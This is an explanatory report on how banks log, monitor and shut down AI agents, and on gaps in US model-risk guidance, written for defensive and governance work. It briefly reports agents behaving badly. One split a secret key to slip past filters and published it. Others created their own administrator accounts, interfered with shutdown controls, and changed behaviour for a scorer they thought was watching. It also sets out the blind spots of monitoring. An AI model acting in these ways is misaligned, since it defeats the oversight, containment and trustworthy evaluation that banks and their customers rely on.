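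An administrator might still be able to tamper with the store, so a bank can link the entries to make tampering visible. A program calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches. Correcting that fingerprint causes a mismatch at entry 501, and so on to the end of the log. An intruder with full control could recalculate the whole chain, but the forged chain wouldn't match the copy of the latest fingerprint that the bank sends to a separate system every few minutes.

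A protected log can still be incomplete or misleading. The gateway can't record activity that bypasses it, and if an agent gives a false reason for opening a file, the log will contain that false reason. Investigators can catch some of these problems by comparing records from different systems. If the database answered 300 queries but the gateway passed on only 200, there is probably another route to the database.

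### Signs of trouble

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. The simplest monitoring uses fixed rules, such as an alert after three refused requests in one session. Refused requests are probably the most useful sign that an agent is stuck and looking for a workaround, because it will usually try several blocked routes before it finds one that works. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a commercial product that looks for such problems, including policy violations.

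A bank can also compare each session with the agent's own history. This avoids judging an agent by human habits, but a new agent has no history, and a model update can make an existing agent's earlier history irrelevant. An agent that is working properly may also look unusual at the end of a quarter, when its work changes.

Some agents get past the rules. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent published a secret access key on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while trying to obtain another team's work. The agent split the key into pieces to evade security controls, so a filter that searches for complete keys would have missed it.

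Another option is to have AI models judge each action before it happens. *FinHarness* (2026) describes a system for finance agents that splits this checking between a cheaper model and a more advanced one, depending on how risky a step looks. On a set of test cases called FinVault, the system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.3% to 15.0%, while the share of legitimate requests the agent approved fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. But an agent that approves so few legitimate requests, even without the checks, is hardly ready for a bank.

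The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

### When an agent uses an employee's login

A complete log can still list an AI agent's actions under an employee's name. If a loan officer lets an AI assistant work in her browser, where she is already logged in, every request arrives under her name and the bank's systems apply her permissions. The same happens when an agent uses a password that an employee saved in a script. The News International reported that banks are studying how to detect this, which suggests that they can't yet do it reliably.

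The request is hard to flag because everything about it is valid. Schuett (2026) pointed out in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* that agents can operate with legitimate credentials and improvise. The password is correct, the laptop belongs to the bank, and the officer is allowed to open the file and may well be at her desk. Comparing the request with her past behaviour is also unreliable, because her behaviour changes whenever she covers for a colleague or rushes to meet a deadline. Many employees also use macros and scripts, so even obviously automated activity may be innocent.

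The best clues are things that a person couldn't do. The officer's account might open 60 files in a minute, or keep working while she is giving a presentation. But an agent may work at a human pace because the loan system is slow. Security software can also analyze typing rhythm and mouse movements, but recording everyone's keystrokes means monitoring the staff very closely.

Requiring a fingerprint or a physical security key at login gives only limited protection, because an agent that can't touch the key can still use the session the officer has already opened. A bank can reduce this risk by asking for the key again before a sensitive action, such as changing payment details.

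Security teams also plant decoys, such as a fake password in a folder that nobody has a reason to search. Anyone who tries the password sets off an alarm, and there are few innocent explanations for trying it. A decoy might catch an agent hunting for credentials, but it won't catch the assistant in the officer's browser, which already has all the access it needs.

### What researchers at Barclays built

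All these methods rely on what an agent does or writes. Researchers at Barclays, a British bank, have tried looking inside the model. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, described a research setup that "reads the mind" of agents and flags when they are about to do something risky. It appears to be the system that two Barclays researchers, Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, had set out in May. The design works in four steps:

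1. Just before the agent's next step, software copies some of the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. It averages them over the last 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, translates these numbers into a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Some of them correspond to recognisable subjects, such as passwords or logging in.
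3. Two simple classifiers, called probes, weigh the features. One estimates whether the agent needs a tool at this point. The other rates the risk of the next action as low, medium or high.
4. A monitor uses the two estimates to allow the step, send it for review or block it.

The researchers tested the probes on two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used a public dataset of agents' work from the chipmaker Nvidia. Looking something up counted as low risk and creating a file as medium. Logging in, sending a message or running a command counted as high. The probe for GPT-OSS rated 987 steps as follows:

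| Actual risk | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (876 steps) | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium (42 steps) | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High (69 steps) | 17 | 3 | 49 |

The probe was right 90.3% of the time, only slightly better than the 88.8% that a program would have scored by calling every step low-risk. More usefully, it caught 49 of the 69 high-risk steps, or 71%, before they happened. It rated 17 of the other 20 as low-risk.

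The probe for tool use might also help catch an agent that skips a step. When the researchers replayed agents' work, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. It could warn a bank when a loan agent is about to draft a decision without checking the repayment history. But in the main test, the probe also indicated that a tool was needed in 23% of the steps that didn't need one.

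The risk ratings were unreliable on new material, matching the expected ratings less than half the time for both models on a second benchmark. In one trading task, the probe rated all five steps as high-risk, including two that only looked up information. Tatsat and Shater also found that simpler probes without the autoencoder were more accurate on the original dataset, but they kept the autoencoder because it lets an investigator see which features set off a warning.

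"High-risk" here also means consequential, whether or not the agent is misbehaving. An agent that emails a customer at an officer's request would get the same rating as one that emails the customer's file to a thief. A bank can use the method only if it can read the model's activations, which the buyer of a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic normally can't do. Nothing in either account suggests that Barclays uses the system on live work.

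### Five hundred false alarms for each real one

Even a far more accurate detector would struggle with the number of harmless sessions. In an invented example, a bank's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and one of them is harmful. The detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It will almost certainly flag the harmful session, but it will also flag 0.5% of the other 99,999, which is about 500. The chance that any particular alert is real is

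*0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 500) ≈ 0.2%*

The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. The last row adds a second check, which forwards 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

| Detector | False alarms a day | Chance of catching the harmful session |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 500 | 99% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 500 | 100% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 50 | 99% |
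| The first detector plus a second check | 25 | 89% |

Catching every harmful session would not change the workload. The second check reduces it greatly, but the bank then misses one harmful session in nine. The calculation also assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same model.

Reviewing 500 alerts at five minutes each would take almost 42 hours, a day's work for five or six people, and would turn up one real problem. The reviewers would probably be reading less carefully within a few days. The Barclays probe would produce even more alerts, since it rated about 2.2% of the lower-risk steps as high-risk. At that rate, 100,000 harmless steps would produce some 2,200 alerts, and a single session may contain dozens of steps.

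AI can take over some of the work of reading security alerts. In the presentation that American Banker covered, Gupta and Mittal said that having AI summarise alerts and gather the evidence cut the average time to detect a threat by 36% and reduced false positives by 16 percentage points. These are their own figures, from work at a car-loan company and a food producer. A person still had to approve every response.

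### What a kill switch has to do

A bank can't shut down its agents 500 times a day, so most alerts call for a milder response. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, told Crosman that a bank should first slow the agent down, then restrict what it can do, then require human approval, and only then stop it completely.

That last step is the job of the kill switch. The name suggests a single button, but a bank has at least four things to do:

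1. **Stop the agent.** The bank ends the program that passes requests between the model and its tools, for every copy of the agent. It also has to stop the scheduler, or a new session will start in half an hour.
2. **Withdraw its credentials.** The bank cancels the agent's login and any tokens it holds. Some systems accept a token until it expires without checking for a cancellation, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived.
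3. **Disconnect it.** The bank blocks network connections from the agent's machine, in case the agent has a credential that nobody knows about.
4. **Find what it started.** The agent may have created other agents, scheduled jobs, queued messages or new accounts, and these can carry on without it.

The fourth task is the hardest. OpenAI's agents, for example, had created their own administrator accounts. Investigators can start by searching a protected log for everything the agent's identity created, then for everything those accounts and programs created, and so on until they find nothing new. This search fails if the agent used an employee's login, because the log then records the agent's actions under the employee's name.

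When a bank stops an agent halfway through a job, it needs to know exactly what the agent has already done. If the agent has sent 250 of 400 payments, the people who take over need to know which ones, or they may pay some suppliers twice. The bank should also save a copy of the agent's machine before wiping it, since the copy may contain the only evidence of what went wrong.

The agent must not be able to reach its shutdown switch. Mawson reported that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including some in which agents interfered with shutdown controls. A bank can run the switch on a separate system with its own administrators. But Duffus and May (2026), of the compliance-software company Wolters Kluwer, warned in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that if the agent runs on a supplier's computers, the power to take it offline may belong to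 the supplier. They advise banks to secure that power in their contracts. Without it, a bank can still refuse the agent's login and block its connections, but it can't stop what the agent is doing elsewhere with data it has already received.

Staff also have to know how to use the kill switch. Meghji's example of runaway automation is Knight Capital, a trading firm that accidentally reactivated an old program in August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff made the problem worse by removing new software from the servers where it was working properly. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told Crosman that a kill switch doesn't count as a control until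 it has been tested in production.

### How many banks have one

Nobody knows how many banks have a working kill switch, and people misread the best-known statistic on the subject. According to the headline of Crosman's June article, 72% of banks lacked kill switches and failure reporting for their AI models. The number comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), an April survey of 230 US banking professionals at institutions ranging from small community banks to those with more than $50 billion in assets.

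The company asked them which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

Answers to that question don't show whether a bank has a kill switch. A respondent whose bank has a decent switch and is excellent at everything else would be in the 34%, while one whose bank has no switch and even worse reporting would not. The 34% is also a share of respondents, not banks, and several respondents may work at the same bank. The question was about AI in general, not agents.

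The misreading seems to have started with Wolters Kluwer itself. Its press release of 28 May said the 34% had reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place" (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). The survey shows only that about a third of these bankers thought stopping a faulty model was the weakest part of their bank's response plan.

### Running the bank without the agent

The Reuters source described backup tests for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, but the published accounts include no details. Duffus and May list the general options: doing the work by hand, following fixed rules, offering a reduced service or switching to another system. The right option depends largely on how long the work can wait.

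| Work | How long it can wait | Plausible fallback | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan processing | Days | Officers prepare the files by hand | Applicants wait, and some go to another lender |
| Fraud detection | Seconds, for a card payment | Fixed rules or an older model | The bank misses more fraud or refuses more honest payments |
| Financial-crime reviews | Days or weeks | Investigators take the most serious alerts first | Unread alerts pile up |

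US banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after they detect it, so the financial-crime team can't let the pile grow forever.

A fallback may not work as well as planned. The officers who used to prepare loan files may have left or lost access to the databases the agent uses. A second agent won't help if the problem is in the model and both agents use it. A bank would also learn little about the third day of a real shutdown from a one-hour test on a quiet Sunday.

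In another invented case, an agent normally reviews the 1,000 financial-crime alerts a bank receives each day. When the bank switches the agent off, staff can clear only 300 a day, so the backlog reaches 2,100 after three days. If the agent can handle 1,200 alerts a day once it is back on, it reduces the backlog by 200 a day and needs more than ten days to clear it without help from staff.

### Why people hesitate

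The manager who has to decide on a shutdown can see that backlog coming, while the danger from the agent is still a guess. On average, stopping is worth it when

*p × H > C*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *H* is the harm that stopping would prevent and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. With a single alert from the invented detector, *p* is about 0.2%, so the harm would have to be 500 times the cost. A manager who asks for more evidence is therefore behaving quite reasonably. But a fast agent can do a lot of damage while someone collects it, as OpenAI learned after its responders let the June run continue.

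Better detection raises *p*, and a good fallback lowers *C*. Duffus and May argue that if managers won't disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it, the kill switch "exists only on paper". Smaller interventions also lower *C*. Pausing one loan session might delay one applicant by half an hour, so a bank could do that on weak evidence and reserve a full shutdown for stronger evidence.

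A bank can also decide in advance that certain events, such as an agent creating an administrator account, always lead to a full stop, and name the person on each shift who may order one. The night manager then doesn't have to weigh a possible theft against 700 unread alerts, or worry about justifying the backlog if the alarm is false.

Before restarting the agent, the bank has to fix the cause, issue new credentials and check what the agent changed. The trouble may have begun days before the first alert. If the agent wrote to 3,000 loan records that week, someone has to work out which ones are wrong, and by then the bank may already have paid out some of the loans.

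## Applying model risk management to agents that the US guidance leaves out

Before a bank launches an agent, or restarts one after a scare, someone has to decide that it is fit for the job. Banks have long made that decision about credit models through model risk management, which is how they test, approve, monitor and document the models they rely on. US regulators left agents out when they rewrote their guidance on model risk management in April 2026, although the largest banks were already using them.

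### The April guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced model risk management guidance from 2011. The Fed's version is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC's is Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn input data into numerical estimates. The definition covers a formula that estimates an applicant's chance of default, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that this definition is narrower than the one from 2011.

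The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

In footnote 3, the agencies wrote that generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". But they added that the way a bank already manages its risks "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for anything the document doesn't cover. A bank that runs agents therefore still has to control them, but must work out how by itself.

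### A boundary through the middle of a loan

Because of the footnote, the guidance can cover only part of a loan decision. Suppose the loan agent reads an application and then uses the bank's credit model to estimate the applicant's chance of default. The guidance covers the credit model but not the agent, which chooses the figures to enter and decides what to do with the result. If the agent copies the wrong year's income from a tax return, even a properly validated model will base its estimate on the wrong income.

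The definition would fit agents badly even without the footnote. A language model is statistical, but much of the loan agent's output is requests to use tools, such as opening a file, rather than estimates. The agencies also describe model risk as the potential for financial harm, which may result from "decisions made based on model output". Usually a person or another system reads an estimate and acts on it, but an agent can do the harm itself before anyone has made a decision.

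On validating agents, too, the fullest public statement from a bank is the July letter to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorganChase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The FSB had drafted a set of sound practices for financial firms and asked for comments, including on whether the draft struck the right balance between AI in general and newer kinds such as agents. JPMorganChase replied with eight practices for governing agents:

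- tracing each action to the agent that took it
- containing the agent
- limiting its identity, authority and access
- checking its actions before they take effect
- deciding when it must defer to a person
- testing it before and during use
- being able to halt or override it
- naming a person who answers for it

Only the testing closely resembles traditional model validation. The bank dated the letter 22 July, a day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it had almost certainly settled on most of this list before it heard the news. That is further evidence that the escapes sped up the banks' work on controls but didn't start it.

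The agencies designed the practices below for conventional models. Applying them to a loan agent is an extrapolation, except where JPMorganChase or a regulator has made the point about agents.

### Listing the agent and explaining its design

A model inventory is a bank's central list of the models it uses or is developing. The entry for a credit model might give its purpose, its owner, the loans it covers and its known weaknesses. A bank can also use a good inventory to find models that depend on the same data or assumption, where one error could affect them all.

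The loan agent's entry would also need to list the underlying model's version, the agent's tools and permissions, and the other agents it can call. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the OCC's November framework for examiners, a bank may also document what an agent is not designed to do, who or what may start it, and when a person should review or suspend it.

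An inventory is most useful when the items on it don't change. A credit model usually stays the same until someone rebuilds it, but the loan agent becomes much riskier when someone connects it to email, even if its name and purpose don't change. Interactions between agents are also hard to list. If a bank has 20 agents that can all pass work to one another, there are 190 pairs to consider, plus chains of three or more.

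Once a model is on the list, validators examine its conceptual soundness, or whether its design makes sense. For a credit model, they might ask why the developers chose a borrower's debt ratio as a predictor, or whether data from a period of low unemployment is much use in a recession. The agencies accept that for some models, it may be more practical to compare results with another model's, or to use methods that help explain how the model reached its answer, than to rely on theory.

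A bank that buys its model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't examine most of the agent's design this way, because it doesn't have the training data or a theory of why the model chooses one step over another. It can examine the parts it designed itself, such as the instructions, the list of tools and the conditions for stopping. A validator might notice that the instructions tell the agent to finish every file by morning but not what to do with a file it can't finish. That would be useful to know, given what OpenAI's agents did with impossible exercises. But sensible instructions don't prove that the agent will follow them.

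### Clean results and harmful actions

Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what later happened. Suppose a credit model predicts that 200 of 5,000 borrowers (4%) will default within a year, but 260 do. If the model were right and the defaults were independent of one another, the number would fall within about 28 of the prediction 19 times out of 20. The model therefore probably underestimates defaults, and the bank can adjust it.

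A bank could similarly compare the loan agent's draft decisions with those of experienced officers and, eventually, with repayments. This would show whether the agent assesses loans well. It would not show whether the agent also copied tax returns to a shared folder, because those borrowers might all still repay on time.

The main difficulty in applying model risk management to agents is that validation compares outputs with outcomes, but an agent can do harm through actions that affect neither. JPMorganChase proposes testing the whole workflow, including the tools the agent uses and the important steps along the way. It suggests checking whether the agent queries databases it doesn't need or opens more customer records than its task requires. For higher-risk agents, it also recommends testing whether someone can induce the agent to exceed its authority.

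Testing the steps brings in a second problem, which is that the worst actions may be too rare to show up. Suppose a bank watches *n* test runs and sees nothing harmful. If the true share of harmful runs is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After a clean test, the bank can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The table applies this limit to a hypothetical bank whose agents run 100,000 sessions a day.

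| Test runs with no harmful action | Highest rate the test leaves plausible | Harmful sessions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Three thousand clean runs can't rule out 100 harmful sessions a day, though the true rate could be far lower, or even zero.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful action and the tests resemble the agent's real work. OpenAI's agents caused trouble when they were stuck and had days to work. A bank that tests its agent on complete loan files, with half an hour for each, might never see how the agent behaves when it gets stuck. It would do better to include cases with missing documents, locked folders and contradictory instructions. These cases make bad behaviour easier to find, but the bank can no longer use the results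 to estimate how often the agent will misbehave in ordinary work.

Unlike a credit model, an agent may also respond to the test itself. OpenAI's agents changed their behaviour to suit a scorer they wrongly believed was monitoring them.

### Monitoring after deployment

Naresh Raheja, a former OCC official, warned Reuters about behaviours that testing misses, which is a reason to monitor agents once they are in use. JPMorganChase had made much the same argument in July, writing that testing before deployment may not be enough, particularly for more capable or riskier agents.

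The April guidance already includes ongoing monitoring, but it is slower. A bank might check each quarter whether its credit model still predicts defaults well and whether the mix of loan applicants has changed. If the model starts to underestimate defaults in January, a report in March may still leave time to tighten lending. But with quarterly reports on the loan agent, the bank could rely on thousands of altered records for weeks before finding out.

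Monitoring an agent also requires different measurements. A falling accuracy rate is the classic sign that a credit model needs attention, but an agent can get more accurate while gathering data it shouldn't have. JPMorganChase wants monitoring that detects manipulated tool results and false information planted in an agent's memory, among other problems. It also suggests checking whether an agent notices when a system it depends on malfunctions, and whether it then stops or makes things worse by retrying. These checks need a continuous record of the agent's actions, whereas many checks on a credit model need only its predictions and the actual outcomes.

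One exception in the April guidance suits agents well. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may sometimes require using it sooner. In that case, they advise the bank to tell users about the model's limitations and to consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For a credit model, this arrangement lasts only until validation is complete. No feasible amount of testing can rule out rare harmful actions by an agent, so a bank could reasonably treat an agent as never fully validated and keep the restrictions for as long as the agent runs.

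### People who can say no

The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough influence to get them fixed. For example, a validator might tell a bank's lending department that its new credit model underestimates losses on restaurant loans. Her challenge isn't effective if the department can launch the model without fixing it.

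An agent needs reviewers with a wider range of skills than a conventional model does. Someone who can spot a flawed default estimate may not know that the agent's login can reach the payroll system, and a security specialist may not notice an unfair loan refusal. The bank could have both review the agent, but it would have to give them the authority to remove a tool or a permission. The lending department will probably resist, because the tool the reviewers want to remove may be the one that makes the agent worth having.

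These reviews usually happen at set points, such as before launch or after a major change, but the agent makes choices all day. The OCC's framework describes two ways for people to oversee those choices. A "human in the loop" approves an output or action before it takes effect. A "human on the loop" monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

Practical ability is the harder condition to meet. If one employee oversees 20 loan agents that each open 200 records a minute, together they open 4,000 records a minute. She may have the authority to stop an agent, but she won't see most of what it does. A bank could use another AI system to pick out what she should review, but a system built on the same model as the agents may not be independent enough for effective challenge.

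### Models the bank didn't build

Banks were buying models long before they bought agents. The agencies acknowledge that a supplier may not share a model's code, data or methods, but still recommend that the bank validate the product and keep checking its results. This is workable for a bought credit score. Even if the bank never learns how the supplier calculates the scores, it can compare them with its own customers' repayments to see whether they predict default.

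With the same approach, a bank could learn whether a bought agent usually drafts good decisions, but not how it behaves in rare situations. The supplier may not know either. OpenAI, for example, was surprised by its own agents. A supplier may also replace the underlying model faster than a bank can validate the agent, for example every two months when validation takes three. The bank could ask for advance notice of changes and the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one, though a small bank may not have the bargaining power to get either.

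JPMorganChase suggested to the FSB that policymakers expect suppliers to maintain minimum controls and give customers enough information to oversee the agents they buy. The proposal is self-interested, because it would shift some work from banks to technology companies. But it is also reasonable, since even the largest US bank can't monitor what a supplier won't let it see.

### What supervisors asked while the guidance was silent

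Leaving agents out of the guidance did not stop examiners from asking about them. By June 2026, the OCC and the Fed were questioning banks about AI in routine examinations, according to three unnamed sources in The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story. One source said that AI came up in every examination. The supervisors wanted to know:

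- where banks used AI in higher-risk work such as lending, identity checks on customers and sanctions screening
- what data the tools could reach, and what kept them within their limits
- whether a bank could shut a system down with a kill switch, and who had the authority to do so
- whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards
- what the bank would do if a system failed, or if a supplier had a safety breach and the bank needed to leave

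Most of these questions are about controlling AI systems rather than checking the accuracy of their estimates. The sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, even though their own guidance had excluded agents two months earlier. They also said supervisors were still learning how banks used AI and weren't yet telling banks what to do. All three sources spoke anonymously, and neither agency confirmed their account.

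The OCC also said in its April bulletin that the agencies planned to issue a public request for information "in the near future" about model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request creates no rules, but it lets agencies gather comments before they decide whether to write any. The request was still only planned when Reuters described it in June, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since. Nothing is known about its questions beyond those broad subjects.

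Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, seemed open to changing the guidance in May, when she said supervisors should assess whether it was "fit for the future". She also chairs the FSB committee that received JPMorganChase's letter, so she has at least one detailed proposal to work from.

### The OCC's partial answer

The OCC issued some supervisory guidance for agents on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title, a term the OCC took from a recent executive order, refers to ordinary AI, not machines smarter than people. The OCC explains in a footnote that its framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers the rest.

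The OCC judges an agent's risk by the possible consequences of failure, the power the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, and gives less weight to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft documents. This departs from the April guidance, in which the agencies excluded fixed-rule software from their definition of a model. A rules-based payment agent might have fallen outside that guidance even without footnote 3, but it could receive some of the closest attention under the November framework.

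According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC still considers some principles of model risk management useful for agents, but its framework allows banks to adapt them to systems that change often, depend on suppliers or respond differently to the same input. Under the framework, a bank may document and test how it would detect and contain a riskier agent's failure and keep operating. Those arrangements can also cover customers' agents that reach the bank from outside.

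The framework is no more binding than the April guidance. Most of its suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. But banks typically comply closely with such documents, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). A larger limitation is that the framework is only for the OCC's examiners, whereas the Fed and the FDIC had joined in the April guidance. A state-chartered bank supervised by one of those two agencies may find the framework useful, but its examiners have not been told to use it.

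### Whether it was a mistake to leave agents out

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, argued that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. It cited a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. The increase is less alarming than it looks because there was little to sue over in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Pape reported that the state attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September wanted it to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

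The agencies' defence is that AI changes too fast. Reuters' sources said in June that it was moving much faster than regulators could learn about it and write rules, so formal guidance might soon be out of date. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) accepted that regulators saw definitive guidance as impractical but argued that banks still had to address the risks. JPMorganChase preferred examples of good practice to fixed technical requirements, as one would expect from a bank that wants to design its own controls.

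Examiners may not need new rules. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely. The June examinations support him up to a point, since supervisors were asking sensible questions about kill switches and access even though they had no guidance on agents.

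The agencies were probably right to keep agents out of this guidance. If they had simply added agents to the definition of a model, banks might have spent months comparing draft loan decisions with repayments and looked less closely at what the agents could access. A bank could have thoroughly documented an agent's validation without noticing that the agent was copying tax returns.

Leaving agents without any common guidance for more than six months is harder to defend. Rapid change is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but some basic advice would not have gone out of date. In April, a bank could already have used a recommendation to list its agents, name their owners, limit their access and practise shutting them down. The OCC's framework contains much of this advice, and little of it depends on what regulators learned between April and November.

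The gap probably matters most at smaller banks. JPMorganChase has the staff to design its own practices and send them to an international regulator. A bank with $5 billion in assets, well below the guidance's $30 billion mark, is more likely to buy its agents than to build them. Footnote 3 leaves the controls to the bank's existing risk management, but a bank that small may never have managed anything like an agent.
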